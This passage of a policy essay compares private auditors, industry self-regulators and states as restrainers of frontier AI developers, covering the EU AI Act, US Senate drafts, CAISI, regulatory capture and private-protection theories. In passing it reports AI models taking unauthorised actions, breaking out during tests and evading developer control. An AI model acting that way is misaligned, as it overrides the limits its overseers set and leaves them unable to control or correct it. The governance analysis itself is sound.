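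Official recognition of the rating agencies arguably made matters worse, because investors who might have done their own checking could rely on a grade that regulators accepted. SB 813 tries to avoid this by requiring the state to announce that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system, though people may overlook the disclaimer. The bill also forbids payment that depends on the result, which would rule out the worst practice of the rating agencies' customers, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

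After the crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new bonds. The final law asked the SEC to study the idea instead, and the SEC never adopted it. The California report recommends only that the state consider assigning AI auditors, so that proposal could also be studied and never adopted. Gujarat's regulator, in contrast, adopted random assignment in 2015.

Assigning auditors requires a pool of competent ones, and for frontier AI the pool is small. A shortage would also make it hard to revoke licences. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its work for Enron, leaving four big firms. In 2005 the US government agreed to defer prosecution of one of them, KPMG, for selling illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the government feared losing another firm. A state with only two qualified AI auditors might be just as reluctant to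 revoke a licence. The European Union has started to build its own pool, appointing 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

### A private regulator with no competitors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to it by law, so these firms can't shop around for a more lenient regulator. Members' fees provide much of FINRA's income.

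FINRA writes rules for its members, but the SEC must approve most of them before they take effect. FINRA examines firms and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the industry. A firm that loses its case within FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can discipline it.

Licensing private auditors is a good way to get a lot of inspection done with few government staff. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms with staff the SEC doesn't have to employ. But this doesn't work without a capable supervisor. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme from a firm that FINRA and its predecessor had examined regularly. The SEC had received detailed warnings about him for years, but its investigators missed the fraud too, so the second layer of checking added little.

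FINRA's power over its members also depends more formally on the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that the US Constitution doesn't let a private body put someone out of business on its own authority. Congress could face the same objection if it let a private AI regulator of the kind Hadfield and Clark describe stop a developer from releasing models. A government agency would probably need to be able to review such an order before it took effect.

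The drawback of FINRA's monopoly is that nobody can replace it with something better. Hadfield and Clark want several regulators so that they can try new methods and find out which work. That makes sense while nobody knows the best way to test a model. A state could get the benefits of both monopoly and competition by letting many auditors compete to supply tests while officials decide which auditor each developer gets. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the state rather than the developer.

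### What the state still has to do

Hadfield and Freedman name four things that only government can supply: legitimacy, baselines that apply to everyone, liability and licensing. The list shows how much of the state a licensing scheme could do without, but the claim that only government can supply these things is stronger for some than for others.

The case for relying on the state is clearest for baseline rules, because only the state can impose a rule on every developer in a country, including those that would never volunteer. A compulsory rule also protects careful companies from being undercut by less careful competitors.

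They are also right about liability for harm to third parties, which matters most here. Two companies can agree by contract to pay for damage they cause each other, but a hospital that never dealt with the developer needs a court to get compensation.

Hadfield and Freedman are right that a company has no legitimate authority to decide for everyone how much risk to accept in return for what benefits, because that is a political question. But whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question that a vote can't help answer, so officials can leave it to private experts and still decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Freedman cite a survey in which nearly 70% of American adults said that government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. This is good evidence that people want public rules, but it doesn't show whether they want private bodies to enforce them.

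The claim about licensing goes too far, because private certifiers can work without a licence when customers care about the result. Several competing organisations certify food as kosher, and shoppers choose the ones they trust. Hadfield and Freedman also say that every durable precedent puts private expertise under public authority, and they include ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet addresses. But the US government ended its oversight contract with ICANN in 2016, and the internet kept working. Internet addresses, like mobile-phone standards, need little enforcement. Private auditors of frontier AI developers do need a public licence, because safety rules have to be enforced and most of the people at risk aren't shoppers who can choose a stricter label.

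Railways show the same division. American railway companies agreed on standard time zones in 1883 without waiting for Congress, because running trains on different clocks inconvenienced all of them. They were much slower to fit automatic couplers, which spared workers from standing between moving cars, and Congress required the couplers in 1893.

Licensing auditors is therefore more a way of using the state than of replacing it. Under California's current laws, a private auditor could find a model dangerous and tell the company, but would have no power over what happened next.

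Even with good auditors, a government needs enough skilled people to judge applicants, repeat some of the auditors' work and recognise a bad report. It must also be willing to revoke an auditor's licence when the auditor has powerful clients. If officials lose the skills to check work they have delegated, they end up trusting whoever does it, which is part of what went wrong when US aviation regulators let Boeing's own staff help certify the 737 MAX.

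A country without such people might rely on another country's. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments could admit only AI systems checked by a verifier licensed somewhere in a trusted network. Shipping already works a little like this. Many countries that register ships let private societies inspect them, and the shipowner usually chooses and pays the society. In 1999 the tanker *Erika*, registered in Malta and certified by an Italian society, broke in two and polluted about 400 kilometres of French coast. French courts later held the society partly responsible, but France had relied on an inspector it had neither chosen nor licensed. A government that accepts foreign licences for AI auditors would still need someone of its own who could judge which licences to trust.

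## What states can do and where they fail

The LessWrong commenter gave the job of protecting the public to the state after ruling out companies for lack of incentive and non-profits for lack of power. A state has far more legal power than anyone else, but to do better than companies or non-profits, it also needs the knowledge to use that power well and an incentive to use it for the public.

### Powers that private bodies lack

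On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of US export controls, which restrict what foreigners may buy or use. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. The government could impose these restrictions even though Congress had passed no AI law. No charity, auditor or group of competitors could have given the same order.

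States have at least six powers over AI developers that private bodies lack:

| Power | In use or proposed for AI |
|---|---|
| Compel information | The European Commission can demand documents from developers and fine those that refuse |
| Tax | Trout has proposed charging developers for risks that insurers can't cover |
| Forbid | Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
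| License | The US Commerce Department decides which Chinese companies may buy certain AI chips |
| Exclude from a market | The Commission can make a developer withdraw a model from sale |
| Prosecute | The US Justice Department took over an investigation into suspected chip smuggling in late 2025 |

Private bodies have weaker versions of some state powers. An app store can refuse to carry a program, but the developer can sell it elsewhere. By contrast, the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes covers every seller in 27 countries, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban protects individuals from abuse rather than the public from catastrophe, but legislators could write a similar rule for models that help people make pathogens.

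### Europe's first months of enforcement

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include all frontier models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the office can use in turn:

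1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those aren't enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code.
3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer that breaks the rules or withholds information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. For a start-up with €20 billion in revenue, it would be €600 million, far less than the $6 billion that the company in the earlier example made by releasing its model a month early. Fines based on revenue weigh most on companies with large businesses outside AI. For a start-up, the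 threat of losing its European customers is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

The office sent its first formal requests before the end of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Unlike METR, the state could ask again and attach a penalty.

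On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported serious incidents to the office, as developers must. But she also said that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, because the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If that is right, a legal demand for information will sometimes fail, whatever the fine, because a company can't hand over what it never recorded.

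The Act's reach is also in dispute. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this excludes the summer's break-ins, since they all happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That is a sensible way to hold a company responsible after an escape, but it does much less to prevent one, because the developer's duties would begin at about the moment its precautions had failed.

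Developers of models on sale before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. But it was still gathering information in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A slow start doesn't prove that the law is ineffective. Christoph recalls that the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its new law on online platforms, but thinks companies began to take that law more seriously once the Commission sent them questions.

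### Who could stop an American model

The United States has no equivalent law, but in September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating one. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. The commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

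Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. The senators had published no text, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the next attempt may look quite different.

Anthropic circulated a rival draft in October. It would let the Commerce Department stop a model only if the department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evaded its developer's control. No other department could stop a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. A lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* called the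 draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The two drafts differ most in who has to wait while a court decides. If the decision takes three weeks, a harmless model might be kept off the market during that time under the senators' draft, while a dangerous one might stay on it under Anthropic's. A wrongly delayed company loses money, which is much easier to put right than a catastrophe, so the senators' approach seems better for the worst dangers.

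The word "imminent" also limits what the government could stop. The early release in the example above had an expected harm of $20 billion, twenty times Anthropic's threshold, but few judges would call a one-in-a-thousand chance imminent. The government would therefore have to allow the release, even though risks like this are why people want a regulator.

### Staff, pay and access

The power to block dangerous models is of little use to officials who can't tell which models are dangerous. The two best-known government bodies that test frontier models are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

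| | UK institute | CAISI | The companies they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | About £66 million a year | About $15 million in 2026 | Anthropic and Accenture alone expect to average at least $400 million a year on AI safety |
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | Enough money for about 60 people at top federal pay, with nothing left for computing | Anthropic moved more than 100 extra people to safety and security in November |
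| **Top pay** | About £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements | About $250,000 | Often several times as much, including shares |
| **Access to models** | By agreement | By agreement | Complete |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that even a limited version of CAISI would need $26 million a year. A congressman proposed raising its budget to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet say how much CAISI would need, according to FedScoop. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the federal pay ceiling is a fraction of what AI companies pay even an average specialist.

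A government institute can do useful testing with much less money than an AI company has. The UK institute has recruited well from the leading labs and from the field's researchers. Its recruits include Jade Leung, who had argued in 2018 that companies should lead AI governance and later became the institute's chief technology officer. The institute discovered Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's resources.

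Access is the bigger weakness. Both institutes belong to a state, but they gain access to companies much as METR does, by invitation. CAISI's agreements with the main US developers, including three agreements it announced in May, are all voluntary. If a company withdrew, CAISI could test only what the public can already use.

CAISI is also politically vulnerable. No statute establishes it, so a president could close it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes rival groups in the White House struggling for control of AI policy. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (*CAISI Letter*, 2026) praised the centre's work but cited a newspaper report that the White House had reined it in.

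CAISI's mission may also be a problem. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says its tasks include guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Officials whose job is to help American AI companies abroad may be reluctant to announce that one of their new products is dangerous. US aviation regulators had a similar double role until 1996, when Congress removed promoting the industry from their main duties.

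### Slow laws and national borders

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* connects such delays to a dilemma that David Collingridge described decades ago. While a technology is new, governments can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive.

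Governments can act much faster when they already have a suitable legal power, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models shows. But legislators wrote export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, not to decide whether a model is safe for domestic use. A quick decision under an old law may therefore be based on the wrong test.

Borders also limit what a state can do. The EU can regulate American developers because they want European customers, and it can order a recall because the models run on the companies' own computers. It has much less leverage over an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. A government could punish people for using the model but couldn't recall the downloaded copies.

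No world government exists to act where states fail. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and they can usually leave, as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Just Security's article considers an international AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear material, but finds the comparison weak in several ways. Nuclear power depends on a few materials that inspectors can count, while AI is hard even to define. Countries also created the nuclear agency when the bombing of Hiroshima was a recent memory. The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections, but Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said it would take time.

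Developers in the United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models, so those two governments could restrain most of the danger for now without action by every state. But each hesitates, as a company does, because strict rules at home might only give the other a lead.

### How an industry captures its regulator

Even a state with plenty of power and knowledge might use them to benefit the wrong people. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can keep out their competitors, and that they usually get the kind they want. His article became the classic account of regulatory capture.

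Companies can capture a government without bribing anyone. Suppose a safety rule would cost six AI developers $200 million each and benefit 300 million residents by $10 each. The rule would cost $1.2 billion and bring $3 billion in benefits, so it is worth having. But each company would gain by spending up to $200 million to defeat it, while a resident who spent $20 defending it would lose money even if the rule passed. Olson's theory of collective action predicts that the companies will organise and most of the residents won't. Good government is a public good, so people undersupply it for the same reason that they undersupply safety.

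Officials also depend on the industry for information, particularly when it understands the technology better than they do, and some hope to work there later. Both pressures are strong in AI because federal pay is far below the companies' salaries.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The LessWrong post cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about regulation. Boeing launched the plane in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient one from Airbus. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to raise its nose in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off.

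US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do certification work on its behalf. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times stronger, but it didn't tell the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had money at stake in that decision, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX needed simulator training.

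In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that.

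Capture explains only part of this. Congressional investigators found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, which fits the definition of capture well. But the FAA also lacked enough specialists to follow a complicated system through years of changes, and Boeing deceived it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. After Boeing broke the settlement's terms, prosecutors revived the case, and a judge dismissed it in 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

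The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once, and pilots must now train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, had the FAA approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal for their managers to pressure them. The FAA also stopped Boeing from certifying each new MAX as fit to fly, and returned part of that job in 2025. Boeing's problems continued after the reforms. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers hadn't refitted four bolts, and the FAA capped production in response.

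Yet flying under this regulator and others like it has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a plane in 1968–1977. By 2018–2022 the risk was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower, even though that period includes both MAX crashes. People who call for a better state can cite this as a clear example of an imperfect regulator overseeing a great improvement.

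Regulators deserve only part of the credit for safer flying, because engines and navigation also improved and airlines lose customers when their planes crash. Regulators also had decades of accidents to learn from, each terrible but limited, with wreckage that investigators could examine. A regulator of frontier AI might have far fewer chances to learn. The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer guide to regulating frontier AI than the average flight is, because in both cases a company under pressure from a rival changes a complicated product faster than officials can follow.

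### Selling chips to China

Governments can also restrain AI by controlling the chips used to train it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, which slows Chinese developers whom American law can't reach directly. If the government cared most about long-term danger, it would probably protect these restrictions.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. By August it had reversed that decision in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200. Trump announced that the government would take 25% of those sales, which gives it a financial reason to approve them.

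*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba half as many, although the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. It also reports that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

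In November Huang resigned amid a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, which it did within 11 days. A president who intervenes to keep a particular person in charge of a company is poorly placed to regulate it.

All this looks like capture, but some officials support the sales because they think Chinese companies that depend on American chips will be slower to develop their own. Lobbying and sincere belief can lead to the same decision, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed.

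Other parts of the state also pushed back. A Republican committee chairman published the licensing records, and on 16 November the Commerce Department acted on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later the department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Members of both parties want the annual defence bill to include tighter limits. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore did less damage than they could have, though it was partly luck that the chips had not been delivered before Congress took an interest.

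### National gain and military competition

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (not Alex Tabarrok, who invented dominant assurance contracts) expects governments to put short-term national benefit first, which is consistent with the chip sales. He thinks this will be most obvious in military competition, because a government that restricts private AI companies will still race to put AI into its own weapons.

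The chip sales support only half of this claim. The government accepted a long-term risk for immediate revenue, but a government preoccupied with military competition would be unlikely to approve sales to companies it links to its rival's army. The EU's law is better evidence of the influence of military competition, since it exempts AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security. European governments were more willing to regulate companies than to regulate their own armed forces.

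Governments have sometimes given up dangerous technology or protected people far beyond their borders, but the examples suggest that they do so when they have little to lose. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, but his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and secretly built a huge programme to make them. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and almost every country eventually joined. Chemical companies were developing substitutes at the time. Many generals and ministers believe they would lose a great deal by holding back on AI.

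Voters may change those incentives. In an NBC exit poll after the November 2026 midterms, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Tabarrok's argument depends on voters not caring much about the danger, so the poll is some evidence against it. However, the question combined AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been concerned about noise from a nearby data centre rather than human extinction.

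The better reply to his argument is that if governments want military AI, they will pursue it whether or not they regulate companies, so leaving the companies alone doesn't remove that danger. Regulation would make matters worse only if it gave the armed forces more control over what companies build.

### When the state is the danger

The US Department of Defense sought that kind of control in early 2026. It had a contract with Anthropic and wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for businesses linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its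 own agreement with the department the same day.

The department had a serious argument. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. If each supplier could veto particular missions, private companies would be making military policy. On this view, if the public wants mass surveillance or autonomous weapons forbidden, Congress should forbid them.

Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough to choose targets and that surveillance law didn't yet account for what AI can do. Officials can lawfully buy a lot of personal data, and an AI system could combine it into a profile of almost anyone. "Any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does, and the commenter's complaint was that the law needs improving.

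Either side could reasonably have ended the contract, since a customer may buy elsewhere and a company may decline to sell. The supply-chain label went further, because it threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the military. The government was trying to remove a safety limit by using its power to shut a company out of a market. If that tactic works, it will also discourage other developers from setting their own limits.

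Courts gave Anthropic some protection, though not consistently. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel order. Officials were also divided. After the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access, according to Transformer.

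These events help explain Anthropic's October draft. The company had lost its military business in February and the use of its best models in June, so it had good reason to want a judge between itself and the government. Requiring a judge would make it harder for an official to punish a developer for refusing to build a weapon, but it would also slow down an honest official who had found a dangerous model.

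## Whether to replace the state or improve it

After the Department of Defense's quarrel with Anthropic, someone might want AI developers restrained, but not by this government. The commenter's last step is compatible with that view, because it allows for replacing the existing state as well as improving it. But "replacing the state" could mean paying private firms to protect people, founding new jurisdictions, or changing a country's rulers or constitution, and these would affect an AI developer very differently.

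### Protection firms instead of police

The economist David Friedman wants private firms to take over the work of police, courts and, if possible, armies. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman (1995) imagines coming home to find his television gone. His protection firm, Tannahelp, has a camera in the living room that filmed Joe Bock carrying the television out. Joe denies it, and has hired his own firm, Dawn Defense, to keep intruders out of his house. Fighting would be expensive, and if the two firms raised their prices to pay for it, a third firm would take their customers, so they go to a private arbitrator and accept the verdict.

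Established firms would choose their courts in advance and could bargain over the law. In Friedman's example, one firm's customers would pay $20,000 a year for a court that imposes the death penalty, and another's would pay $40,000 a year for one that doesn't. The second firm pays the first $30,000 to accept a court without the death penalty, and both are better off.

This could work tolerably well after an ordinary break-in. If a developer's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's protection firm would approach the developer's protection firm, as Tannahelp approached Dawn Defense. The developer wouldn't need to be a client of the hospital's firm, because Friedman's firms may defend their customers against anyone.

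The scheme does much worse with a risk to everybody. In the earlier release example, a company earned $6 billion by skipping a month of tests and imposed $20 billion of expected harm. The public's protection firms should be willing to pay the company to wait, but Friedman guesses that a country like the United States would have closer to 10,000 such firms than three. If all were the same size, each firm's customers would gain $2 million from the delay, whether or not their own firm helped pay for it. At least 3,000 firms would have to share the cost, and each would do better to let the others pay.

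Friedman recognises this problem in national defence. A missile interceptor can't protect only the people who paid for it. An insurance company that funded interceptors would have to charge more than its competitors, so it would lose customers but still be protecting them. He suggests paying for defence through charity, endowed local organisations and a sense of obligation like the one that makes people tip taxi drivers. If none of that worked, he would keep a tax-funded defence and go on looking for a substitute. An AI catastrophe is much more like a missile attack than the theft of a television, so Friedman's own reasoning allows for a state to protect against one.

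He also argues that murderers couldn't protect themselves by hiring a firm with lenient courts, because no other firm would accept a court that permitted murder. This argument depends on nearly everyone agreeing about murder. But people disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a developer could probably find a respectable firm that shared its view.

### Why one firm might win

The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that protection firms would go on competing. In Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), conflicts between them can end in three ways:

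- One firm keeps winning, and the loser's clients switch to it.
- Each firm wins near its own headquarters, and people move or switch until each has its own territory.
- The firms are evenly matched and agree to obey a common court.

In each case almost everyone in an area ends up under one system, which closely resembles a minimal state. Nozick thinks protection differs from other products because its value depends on how strong other people's protectors are. A decent car is still useful if the neighbour has a better one, but a decent protection firm may be useless if the neighbour's is stronger.

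A writer for Mises Wire objects that Nozick's argument stops at an arbitrary point. If winning keeps attracting clients, everyone should eventually join, but Nozick needs some people to stay outside so that the dominant firm can become a state by restraining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that firms sharing a court might still compete on price and service, and so may not amount to a state.

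For AI, whether the dominant firm counts as a state matters less than whether it could give orders to a developer that never hired it. Nozick thinks it could give some. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he argues that people who enforce their own rights put everyone nearby at risk of open conflict, or at least in fear of it, so the firm may forbid this if it compensates them.

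Nozick's reasoning seems to extend to reckless developers. He lets people infringe others' rights here if they pay full compensation, but nobody can compensate the dead, so a developer that might kill people can't avoid the prohibition by offering to pay. The principle can't forbid every small risk of death, because that would rule out driving, so someone would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

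The difficulty is again who pays. Suppose the dominant firm had 300 million clients and owed the developer $6 billion for making it wait. Each client would pay $20 and avoid about $67 of expected harm. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's minimal state doesn't tax anyone and lets people try to free-ride on its work at their own risk. A client who cancelled would save $20 and be just as safe from the catastrophe. The dominant firm could prevent this by making everyone pay, but then it would be an ordinary state.

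### Founding new countries

Friedman's argument depends on customers being able to leave. He imagines a world where everybody lives in a house trailer and moving abroad costs nothing. When the president of France announces conscription and new military taxes, nearly everyone leaves the country by the next day.

Some people want to bring the real world closer to that one. In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposed that an online community with shared values buy land in many places, connect it through the internet and eventually seek recognition from existing governments. On this view, governments perform badly partly because starting a new one is hard. Founders could write modern laws without first persuading an old country's voters, and people could join the community whose laws they liked. A community that cared about AI safety might adopt strict rules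 within months and show others how well they worked.

The experiments so far depend on existing states. Próspera, a private zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses in regulated industries choose among several countries' rules or propose their own. In 2022 Honduras repealed the law that allowed such zones. Its Supreme Court later declared them unconstitutional, and the company behind Próspera claimed nearly $11 billion in compensation.

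More jurisdictions could help with a best-shot good, since one of them might invent a better way to inspect data centres that the others could copy. They are much worse for a weakest-link good, because a developer could move to a single lax jurisdiction and lower everyone's protection. If each new jurisdiction independently had a 5% chance of choosing dangerously lax rules, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten would do so, and a chance of over 99% that at least one of 100 would.

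An AI developer can't yet move easily between countries, because it needs chips, electricity, researchers and customers, and large states control access to most of these. A company that registered on an island but trained its models in Texas would still be within reach of the US government. Developers could escape regulation more easily if training became cheap enough to do anywhere. People at risk can't protect themselves by moving, because an engineered disease could spread to whatever country they chose.

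### New rulers or a new constitution

Overthrowing a government would be a poor way to make AI safer. Friedman, who would like to abolish government, opposes violent revolution because disorder frightens people into demanding a stronger state. He gives Napoleon and Hitler as examples of what can follow. Officials would also be less able to guard model weights during a revolution.

Lawful constitutional change is safer but slow. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states. The most recent amendment, about congressional pay, took effect in 1992, more than 200 years after Congress proposed it.

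Elections replace rulers much faster. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But new leaders inherit the same agencies, budgets and shortage of specialists, so they will have to improve the state after winning control of it.

### Comparing real institutions with ideal ones

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised Kenneth Arrow for a mistake that is easy to make in this debate. Arrow had argued that private companies would invest too little in research because it is risky, and that government or some other body not run for profit should therefore pay for it. Demsetz objected that a fault in the market doesn't show that government would do better. He called this the nirvana approach, which means condemning a real institution for falling short of an ideal one without asking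 whether any real alternative would be better.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds three versions of the mistake in AI policy:

- **The grass is always greener on the other side.** People notice that AI companies want profit and turn to government without asking whether officials have the knowledge or speed to do better.
- **The free lunch.** People propose a rule without counting its cost. Zhang cites Chinese rules that forbid so many kinds of output that they could turn ChatGPT into a "Sorry"GPT.
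- **People could be different.** People compare AI with a world that has no risk, or one where nobody ever speaks carelessly.

The commenter's first four steps are open to the first of these charges, because the commenter doesn't examine the state in any of them. The fifth step, about regulatory capture, is a point Demsetz makes himself.

Opponents of regulation make the same mistake. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* says we put up with governments "because the alternative is generally worse", but makes no such comparison for AI. Commenting on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo complained that it told supporters of regulation about flaws in government that they already knew well. Listing those flaws doesn't settle the disagreement if both sides accept them.

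Zhang's own remedy has the same weakness, because it compares an ideal market with a real government. Zhang expects companies under enough market pressure to make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", and says self-regulation works especially well when users can see the improvement. It may therefore work for a chatbot's answers, but not for dangers that customers can't see. Zhang also wants policymakers to show how AI enlarges existing risks before they propose new rules. This is good advice for misinformation or bias, but there is no long record of loss of control over AI to use for comparison.

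The commenter shows only that nobody has proved another candidate better than a failing state. It doesn't follow that the state is the best candidate, and even the best candidate can be bad enough to do harm. On a remote island, a dentist might be the person best qualified to perform surgery, but whether the dentist should operate depends on how the patient would do without surgery. The inference that the state is the best candidate is strongest where someone must make a developer stop, and weak for research.

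The choice between replacing and improving the state needs the same kind of comparison. To use invented numbers, suppose the present state would prevent 30% of dangerous releases and an excellent new one would prevent 80%. If an attempt to replace the state has a 25% chance of producing the excellent one and otherwise leaves nobody in charge, it prevents 20% on average, which is less than the present state prevents. A reform with a 60% chance of raising the present state's figure to 45%, and otherwise no effect, prevents 39% on average. Replacement would need almost an even chance of success to do better than that. Anyone who compares only 80% with 30% is making the mistake Demsetz described.

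### Whether private rules keep the law away

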